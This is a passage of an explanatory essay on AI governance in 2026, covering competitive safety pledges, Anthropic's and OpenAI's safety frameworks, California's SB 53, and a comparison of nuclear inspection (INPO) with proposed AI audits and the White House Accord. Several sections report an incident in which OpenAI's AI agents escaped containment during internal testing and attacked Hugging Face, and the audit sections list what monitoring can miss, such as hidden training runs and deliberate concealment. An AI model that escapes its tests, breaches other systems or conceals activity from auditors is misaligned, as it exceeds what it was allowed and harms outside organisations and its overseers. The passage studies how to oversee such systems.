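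The distinction also depends on there being other suppliers. Only a few companies can build the most capable models, and OpenAI says that several of them generally share its red lines. If they all refused the same use on grounds of conscience, they might together veto a lawful government policy. Congress could respond by compelling them to supply the government or by funding a public alternative. In February 2026, however, only one company refused, and a rival took its place the next day.

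## Safety promises between rival AI companies

When Anthropic refused the Department of Defense's terms, it risked losing customers. A developer that slows its research to make it safer also risks falling behind rivals that do not. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that each company was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

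### A game between two companies

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while all three worked at OpenAI, describes how competition can lead AI companies to invest less in safety. A company certain to be first would invest in safety as far as customers, courts and regulators made it worthwhile. Once it has rivals, it can move faster by testing less. Its rivals are then likely to finish further behind, so they test less too. The companies end up in roughly the same order as they would have anyway, but with more dangerous products.

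Drug makers also gain from reaching the market first, yet they do not generally compete by abandoning safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that regulators, courts and customers penalise them for failures. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

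Suppose two companies must each choose between developing a model carefully and rushing it. The table gives one company's payoffs, and the other faces the same numbers.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 6 | 1 |
| Company rushes | 8 | 3 |

Both companies would rather earn 6 each by being careful than 3 each by rushing. But each earns 2 points more by rushing, whatever its rival does. If *p* is the chance that the rival is careful, being careful earns an average of 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 5*p*. Rushing earns an average of 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 5*p*. The difference is 2 for any value of *p*, so trust alone doesn't change which choice earns more. A company that fully believed its rival's promise to be careful would still rush, expecting to earn 8 rather than 6.

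Now suppose that penalties cut the payoff for rushing alone from 8 to 5. If *p* is the probability that the rival is careful, the expected payoff is 3 + 2*p* for rushing and 1 + 5*p* for care, so care is the better choice when *p* exceeds two thirds. A company that sees an 80% chance of a careful rival expects 5 from care and 4.6 from rushing, so it takes care. At 50% it expects 3.5 from care and 4 from rushing, so it rushes.

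Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, by which they mean only *p*, a company's confidence that the other will be careful. The other four are the payoffs. After the penalty, improving any one payoff by one point lowers the confidence a company needs to cooperate from two thirds to one half.

| Factor | Change in payoff | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
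| Shared upside | Both careful: 6 to 7 | Customers pay more for reliable AI |
| Low exposure | Careful alone: 1 to 2 | A company that waits keeps its staff and customers |
| Low advantage | Rushing alone: 5 to 4 | Courts award larger damages |
| Shared downside | Both rush: 3 to 2 | An accident would turn the public against the whole industry |

Problems with payoffs and problems with beliefs therefore need different remedies. Fines, liability and customers' choices can change what a company gains by rushing, while inspection and a record of kept promises can change what its rivals expect it to do. In the first game, no amount of evidence about the rival helps. In the second, two companies that each expect the other to rush will both rush and earn 3, even with the penalty in place.

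A penalty on every company that rushed would remove the need for trust. If the penalty took 3 points from both payoffs for rushing, a company that rushed would get 5 against a careful rival and 0 against a rushing one. A careful company would get 6 and 1, so being careful would be the better choice whatever its rival did.

Askell and colleagues note an exception in which more trust can do harm. Suppose the original payoffs apply, except that a company earns 4 instead of 1 when it alone is careful, because customers value safety so much. Being careful is then the better choice only if the chance that the rival is careful is below one third. A company that became more confident that its rival would be careful would have a stronger reason to rush.

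Real companies can be more or less careful, may cut corners without realising it, and may disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which helps because each can reward or punish what the other did last time. Repeated dealings help less if a single breakthrough could decide the race. Askell and colleagues also assume that being first is valuable, although companies that come second can often copy the leader's research and avoid its mistakes. The researchers treat companies as if they cared only about profit, but they do not believe this and warn that the assumption can become self-fulfilling.

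### Anthropic's scaling policy

Developers have mostly made their promises in safety frameworks, which are published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic released an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy borrowed its safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, explains how the levels worked for biological weapons. A model at level 2 might give instructions for making them, but not reliably, and in no more detail than an internet search would. A model at level 3 could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make them, so Anthropic had to protect its code better and block dangerous answers. If it could not do this at once, it had to weaken the model or postpone its release.

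The policy affected a launch in February 2025, when Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that the new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were about to release models of their own, and Amodei was completing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He delayed the launch for further tests, a decision he called painful. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. In this case the policy overrode a commercial deadline, but only for days.

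In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had also made a more demanding promise to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their capabilities. In February 2026, the month it refused the Pentagon's terms, it gave up that promise as a unilateral commitment. The revised policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic still committed to considering a delay, but only if it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

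Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is the lower payoff in the first row of the game, and it would also harm the public, because the careful company would no longer be doing safety research on the most advanced models. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, thought the change understandable, but he told TIME he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm.

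Both arguments have force, but the revision also damaged Anthropic's credibility, which is hard to rebuild. The original promise was useful to other companies because it helped them predict what Anthropic would do under pressure. Anthropic dropped it when the pressure came, so rivals now have reason to discount its next promise. A company that had never promised a pause would have lost less credibility by racing.

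### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Some frameworks have allowed for careless rivals from the start. In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the danger would then be small. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act.

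OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, its rules for judging dangerous capabilities. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

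These clauses limit a company's exposure, and in a repeated game they could also deter carelessness, because a developer gains less from it if it expects rivals to follow. But this works only if each company can tell what the others have done. Askell and colleagues warn that distrust can reinforce itself. If OpenAI mistook a rival's secret safeguards for missing ones and relaxed its own, the rival could cite that decision as a reason to relax its safeguards too. The researchers suggest some forgiveness, so that one error doesn't end cooperation. The conditions in OpenAI's clause allow for a little forgiveness, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

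A promise to slow down only if everyone else does is safer for the company than an unconditional one, but less useful to anyone else. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a critical technology blog, calls an earlier Anthropic pledge of this kind "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". This is too dismissive, because a company can use such a pledge to tell governments that it would accept a common rule, which would change the incentives for every company. But the pledge gives rivals no reason to slow down first.

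### Scoring the White House pledges

Rivals and the public could judge these promises more easily if they knew whether companies had kept earlier ones. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased models from theft and reporting on safety. The White House set up no system to check whether companies kept them.

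On the first anniversary, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original companies what they had done, and six replied. It found progress on testing and on marking AI-generated content, but less on sharing information. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined all 16 companies more systematically. It divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each worded as an extract from the pledge. A company scored 1 if its own public documents showed it had met the indicator, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

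The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership may have encouraged them to do more, or large developers may both join such bodies and publish more about themselves.

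Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but the individual scores they describe fit only 17%. Some of the companies that scored zero probably kept their defences secret, since describing them in detail might help a thief. Others mostly do not develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

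The high scores also need careful interpretation. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made neither received the points automatically. Meta's partnership with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. That pledge was so vague that the researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard.

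Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what they had chosen to publish by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. They considered this fairer because it let companies control their own scores, but it means the study measures disclosure more directly than conduct. A company that kept a promise but published no evidence of it scored 0. The companies had never promised to publish such evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting. The study also cannot show whether a company acted because of the pledge. For example, all 16 reported what their models could do, but they had good commercial reasons to do so anyway.

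OpenAI ranked first, but none of the 30 indicators measured whether a company could contain its models during testing, which OpenAI failed to do in 2026. A rival estimating *p* would learn from the study that OpenAI explained itself well, but not how it behaved unobserved. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what would count as keeping them, and that companies report on each one, perhaps within six months.

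### What California's SB 53 makes enforceable

California turned part of this voluntary system into law with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and describe how they reduce them. They must also publish a report before deploying a new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. The risks they must assess include a model evading human oversight while the company uses it internally.

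Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, so neither a rival nor a member of the public can sue over a broken promise. The law does not set how demanding a company's promises must be, and a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

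This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI, and it kept its Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain, the campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, compared the two frameworks.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
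| A model reaches a critical capability | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside experts | They evaluate models and test safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Decides whether models cross thresholds and safeguards suffice | No such role |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely left out |

OpenAI's most restrictive promises are therefore in the document it did not write for the regulator. Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its scaling policy. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as proof that a developer will write one document for the law and another "for real". A more charitable explanation is that a company may want to keep experimenting with ambitious internal rules without risking a fine whenever one proves impractical. But the effect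 is the same for a rival deciding whether to rely on those rules, because the state cannot fine OpenAI under its compliance framework for breaking a promise that appears only in its other document.

The Preparedness Framework also has weaknesses. OpenAI was supposed to consider updating it at least once a year, but by September 2026 it had not changed it since April 2025. It had also put off specifying safeguards for models with critical capabilities until a model came close to having those capabilities. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had to improvise when its Astra model reached that point in cybersecurity.

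In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety rules. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed with their workloads until training runs met the new requirements (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). The new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A rival that skipped the monitoring could use that computing power to build a better model.

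This may help explain why OpenAI later that month asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. A company that has decided to pay for monitoring gains if its competitors must pay too. The request is still in the public interest, since it would make all developers bear a cost that only careful ones bear now.

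At present the fines are too small to change companies' incentives much. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Repeated violations would cost more, and the publicity might too, but the fine alone would hardly deter a company that expected to gain months on its rivals.

SB 53 probably changes beliefs more, especially by protecting employees. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a senior colleague if they reasonably believe that the company has violated the Act, or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to the public. The company may not punish them or use a contract to silence them. Employees can sue over retaliation and recover legal costs. Large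 developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and pass reports to directors at least quarterly.

Such employees know things that the researchers scoring the White House pledges could not find out, but their protection is limited. Suppose a safety engineer at OpenAI had thought in June 2026 that the company should stop the tests that later led to the Hugging Face attack. She might have found it hard to show that she reasonably feared a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If the company had broken a commitment in its compliance framework, she could have reported that instead, but a narrower framework gives employees fewer breaches to report.

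How much SB 53 reveals will also depend on how officials apply it. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect California's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's 13 authors, was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust earlier in 2026.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no particular incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would use the time to improve its security and the alignment of its models (how well their behaviour fits human values and intentions). It would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic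 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company was moving technical staff to this work and building computing systems to better protect its model weights. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

Amodei argued that six weeks is a substantial delay in this industry because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to twelve months. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require the same kind of wait, but for 60 to 90 days, from every frontier developer.

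The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The six-week delay has a small effect because it applies to one stage of work on one model, while the rest of Anthropic's research continues. The project thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

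The project expects the 14-day wait to matter more than the training delay, which sounds like the larger concession, provided Anthropic keeps to the wait throughout the period in which AI speeds up AI research. The wait would then postpone the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges. The AI Futures Project also campaigns to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, so it has a reason to find Anthropic's steps too small, but that does not explain why it rates the 14-day wait so much more highly than the training delay.

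A delay of two or three days can do little for safety directly, beyond whatever Anthropic accomplishes in the six weeks. Any larger benefit would have to come from its effect on other companies. The delay should lead a rival to consider Anthropic more careful only if a less careful company would have been unlikely to do the same. That depends on how much Anthropic gave up by delaying and on whether anyone else can see it.

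Tech Trenches doubts both. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see training start. The company also kept selling its latest products, releasing new Claude models in September and November. Its October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors. The prospectus makes the delay more believable, since a false statement there could bring legal penalties. But it also shows that the November announcement presented an earlier decision to a new audience.

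Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise makes it harder to argue that restraint was expensive, but it does not show that investors welcomed the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that afternoon when MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. Anthropic may have made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei said in October that this had probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months.

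Even a convincing signal might not change what rivals do. In the first version of the game, a company that learns its competitor is being careful still earns more by rushing, and it can learn from a six-week delay when to do so. In the second version, the same news could raise the company's confidence above two thirds and make care worthwhile. A delay by one company is therefore most useful where penalties or customers have already reduced the reward for rushing.

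Amodei thinks that a company leading by example can also change the rewards for being careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had persuaded them. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, a careful company gains staff that a careless one loses, which reduces both what it risks by being careful and the advantage of rushing. Mowshowitz objects that applicants may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. He also thinks that a company leading by example has to stay near the front, and so speeds up the race it hopes to make more responsible.

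There is some evidence that AI companies copy each other's safety promises. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to admit independent evaluators after Amodei's first essay on the subject in September. A company loses much less ground by admitting evaluators than by stopping a training run, so this is weak evidence that rivals would copy a delay. Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

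Lifland proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, a much stronger signal meant to show China that the United States was serious about an agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action by developers with government measures that shift their incentives and make monitoring easier. That would address both payoffs and beliefs, but OpenAI had not yet published its detailed proposals for pacing. Meanwhile, an evaluator inside Anthropic could confirm when training starts in January and what the company did in the weeks before, which would give OpenAI more information than Amodei's essay can.

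## Outside inspection: nuclear operators after 1979 and AI developers in 2026

Companies that can't rely on each other's promises can let inspectors in. American nuclear operators did this after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the worst accident in US commercial nuclear power. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the regulator's requirements was not enough, and told operators to set and enforce higher standards of their own. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do so.

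### How the evaluations work

By 2010 INPO was evaluating each of the country's 66 nuclear sites about once every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months, and the rest worked at other companies' plants and joined for a single visit. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing and reviewing its report. It examined equipment, training and safety culture, and watched how staff handled simulated emergencies.

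INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of sites had a 1, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 operators in a private room and read out every site's grade. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a dinner with a larger audience, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

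Operators also paid less to insure sites with good grades through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they own jointly. An operator that left INPO risked losing its cover and would have struggled to replace it. According to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), the company underwrites essentially all the property insurance of American nuclear utilities.

INPO has no legal authority over operators. That authority belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office, found that the NRC carried out about 6,000 inspections a year and did not use INPO's evaluations in place of them. NRC inspectors based at each plant had to read INPO's reports but could not keep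 copies or use them as a basis for regulatory action.

INPO needed the NRC most at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and several letters, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. This private peer pressure achieved little until the NRC used its legal powers to order the plant to shut down. The owner then submitted a restart plan, which a panel convened by INPO condemned as seriously flawed. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

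### Why the operators submitted

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on more than a hundred interviews to explain why an industry with appalling safety practices accepted this scrutiny. The main reason, as the title suggests, was that an accident at one plant would hurt every operator. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that the public and regulatory backlash after Three Mile Island badly damaged the whole industry's profits, so careful operators had a financial reason to worry about careless ones.

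That shared interest sometimes discouraged openness. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to reveal damaging facts about both companies. According to Trout, other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they abruptly did.

Operators' financial interest in one another's safety had not been enough before the accident. Since 1975, federal law had required every operator to help pay for a major accident at any plant, but they would pay only after it happened. Operators created an effective body to police each other only after living through an accident and starting to pay premiums in advance. Supporters of the arrangement also think it depends on a constant threat of stricter regulation.

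Operators had less to lose by cooperating than most companies would. In 1979 they were mainly utilities whose prices the state controlled, and they seldom competed for customers, so one company could show another how to maintain a pump without losing business to it.

### What improved

American reactors improved greatly over the next three decades. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures that INPO's president, Jim Ellis, gave in 2010 to the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In the 1980s, a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible output in a year and shut down automatically about seven times. By 2010 it produced about 91%, and the average reactor had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. The shutdown and exposure figures are more relevant to safety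 than output, which mainly measures reliability.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined, so researchers cannot compare the American plants it inspected with similar ones it did not. The NRC also became stricter after the accident, and operators gained decades of experience.

Changes in ownership also affected safety. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers, which sold electricity at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at these reactors with changes at those the utilities kept, and found that safety improved after the sales. INPO inspected both groups, so its inspections alone can't easily explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that owners who sell at market prices lose revenue whenever a safety problem stops a reactor. *Despite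 previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (Hausman, 2014) argues that managers in these markets gain by avoiding safety incidents.

The NRC deserves some of the credit, but GAO's *Preventing Problem Plants Requires More Effective NRC Action* found that it had let safety problems persist at some plants, partly because it relied heavily on operators' assurances that they would make changes. INPO's inspections may have mattered most where the NRC trusted operators too much.

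### Who sees the results

Operators let INPO see their weaknesses partly because its findings would not be made public. INPO told GAO that publishing its evaluations would make staff less candid and operators more defensive. A company facing public criticism might do only what the rules required, while INPO wanted it to do more. In 1990 a federal court accepted that the NRC could lawfully keep INPO's safety reports confidential.

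This secrecy could keep safety warnings from the public. Both INPO and the NRC warned operators about problems that might affect other plants, but only the NRC published its notices. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a notice because INPO had already sent a warning. One case concerned faulty settings on a type of pressure-relief valve, which had caused trouble at three plants. Operators learned that their own valves might have the same fault, but people living near the plants might not have known. Such cases were few compared with the roughly 180 notices the NRC issued in the same period, and operators still had to report individual events publicly. GAO nevertheless recommended that the NRC publish its own notice even when INPO had already sent a warning.

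INPO's confidential reports can build trust among operators, but they give the public no evidence about whether to trust those operators. People outside the industry also have reason to doubt INPO's independence, since operators pay for it and their executives sit on its board. Ellis said it could not legally act as an advocate for the industry. But INPO had earlier accused NRC staff of interfering in the management of many plants, as Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review* reported. The secrecy was tolerable mainly because the NRC, a separate public agency, inspected the same plants and published much of what it found.

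### Verifiable claims about AI

A nuclear plant is hard to hide, and its operator must account publicly for an unplanned shutdown. An AI developer can train a model that nobody outside the company knows about. In 2020 Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and many co-authors argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that developers needed to make verifiable claims, statements specific enough for others to test against evidence. They wanted such claims to help competitors as well as users and regulators.

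An outsider can do little with a company's claim that it has tested its new model thoroughly. If the company names the tests, the version of the model and the safeguards in place, an inspector can repeat the tests and check that customers are using the same version. These details are useful only if the company gives the inspector enough access to find out if they are false.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out how inspectors could get that access. They propose four levels of assurance, and at each higher level the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

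| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Several versions of one system and some internal documents, over weeks or a few months | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Some of the models' internal workings, incident records and samples of training logs, with staff interviews, over months | Problems in areas not sampled, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
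| 3: high | All models, major decisions as staff make them, and continuous monitoring, over years | Very sophisticated deception or compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | All of this, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they judged that developers could reach the first level immediately and the second by mid-2026. The third might be feasible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, but only with heavy investment. The fourth is meant to be strong enough to verify a treaty between the United States and China.

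They also warn against judging a whole company by the part that is easiest to examine. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, a level 1 audit of a finished OpenAI model would not have covered the internal test during which the agents escaped. At level 2, an auditor with access to incident records might have learned that agents had crashed a server on 4 July, if she sampled the right records. At level 3, she could have questioned the advice of 27 June to let the tests continue.

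### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses

The estimated cost is small for a developer with Anthropic's revenue. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million for each of 104 reactors.

Auditors' independence is harder to secure than their funding. An auditor whom the company pays may worry about losing the next contract, even if her fee does not depend on her findings. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the developer to pay for level 3 audits, and they want progress by the end of 2026 toward new ways of paying for all audits. They also propose standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and an oversight body that would have government-approved standards and could revoke bad auditors' accreditation.

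INPO's history suggests that whether a company can choose its inspector matters more than who pays for the inspection. Operators fund INPO, but a plant with a bad grade can't hire a different institute. A single inspector could still be too lenient with every plant, which is one reason the NRC's separate inspections matter.

Auditors also need technical expertise. INPO gets it by matching the industry's salaries and borrowing its engineers. In AI, many people with that expertise own shares in the companies they would inspect. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. Some of those who wrote the proposal work for organisations that test AI models or insure AI companies, so they could gain from the market it would create.

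The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public would see a summary or a redacted version. The public version should state what the auditor examined, what was left out and why, and the level of assurance. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. Under these rules, the public would learn more than it does from INPO, without trade secrets or instructions for an attacker being published.

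### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

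- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment and prevent them from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure someone fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

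The first layer covers the kind of failure that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported that year. It applies during training, so it could cover experiments like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. The accord also lets a company's auditor report directly to its directors, which might help OpenAI's safety committee when managers do not report an incident.

The third layer is narrower than it first appears, because an auditor who checks whether controls are "operating as intended" tests them against the company's own intentions. If a company designed its monitoring to cover only finished models, the monitoring could pass the audit while missing everything that happened in training. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors compare a company's practices with regulations and the industry's best practice. The accord says that the companies will meet to establish standards, but,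 as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, it does not create a common auditor or a single testing method.

On 3 December the White House met the companies again and announced dates. Its list named SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* sets out what they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
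|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal safety team, hired an outside auditor and announced a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Put in place minimum internal standards for its controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance, which it only "will aim" to do |

Under these dates, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards the auditor will apply. An auditor hired on the last permitted day will have 31 days before the committee is due to meet. That is enough for a short level 1 audit, but a level 2 audit takes months. It is unclear whether "minimum internal standards" means one minimum for all six companies or a separate one for each.

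The accord contains no penalty for failure. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Someone might sue a company that falsely told customers or investors it had met a commitment, but a company that admitted missing a deadline would face little legal risk. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

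### The accord beside the nuclear institute

| Feature | INPO | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | One institute for the whole industry | An auditor that each company hires |
| Standard | Common objectives above the legal minimum | Controls that each company designs, with minimum standards to follow |
| Frequency | About every two years | Not specified |
| Comparison with rivals | Chief executives hear every site's grade | None |
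| Financial consequence | Higher premiums or loss of insurance | None |
| Public authority | A regulator that can close a plant | No regulator with that power over AI models |
| What the public sees | Regulator's findings, but not INPO's grades | Nothing that the auditor must publish |

The most serious difference is that AI developers have no regulator. INPO could press Peach Bottom's owner for years because the NRC could close the plant. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system under which federal officials examine frontier models before release, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) recounts. Its framework was confidential, and in September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked the president to publish it. The public could at least read the NRC's findings on nuclear plants, though not INPO's. California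 can sue a developer or fine it under SB 53, but it doesn't license models or station inspectors inside the companies.

The accord also covers only companies that chose to sign it, and Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese developers did not. *Beyond Training* (2026) rated 20 methods of governing deployed AI models under four kinds of regime, and industry self-regulation came out weakest because it can't compel companies that don't join. Three of the methods use technical proofs to show what a model or computer has done, and these would not work without a trusted outsider to vouch for the proofs. The self-regulation rating assumes there is no independent certifier. The accord's auditors might improve on it, but only if someone makes sure they are competent and independent.

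AI developers would find it difficult to copy INPO's peer inspections, because an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would see ideas worth billions of dollars to her employer. Using professional auditors would avoid some of this problem, but chief executives would no longer face the pressure of hearing their grades in front of their rivals. The companies could restore some of that pressure by having every auditor use the same scale and sharing the results with all six boards.

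It is also less clear that AI developers would suffer for each other's accidents. Three Mile Island hurt companies that had nothing to do with it, and an AI accident on that scale might do the same. But after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, California sued only OpenAI, and Anthropic completed its stock market listing four months after the attack. So far, a developer has had little reason to believe that a rival's carelessness will ruin it.

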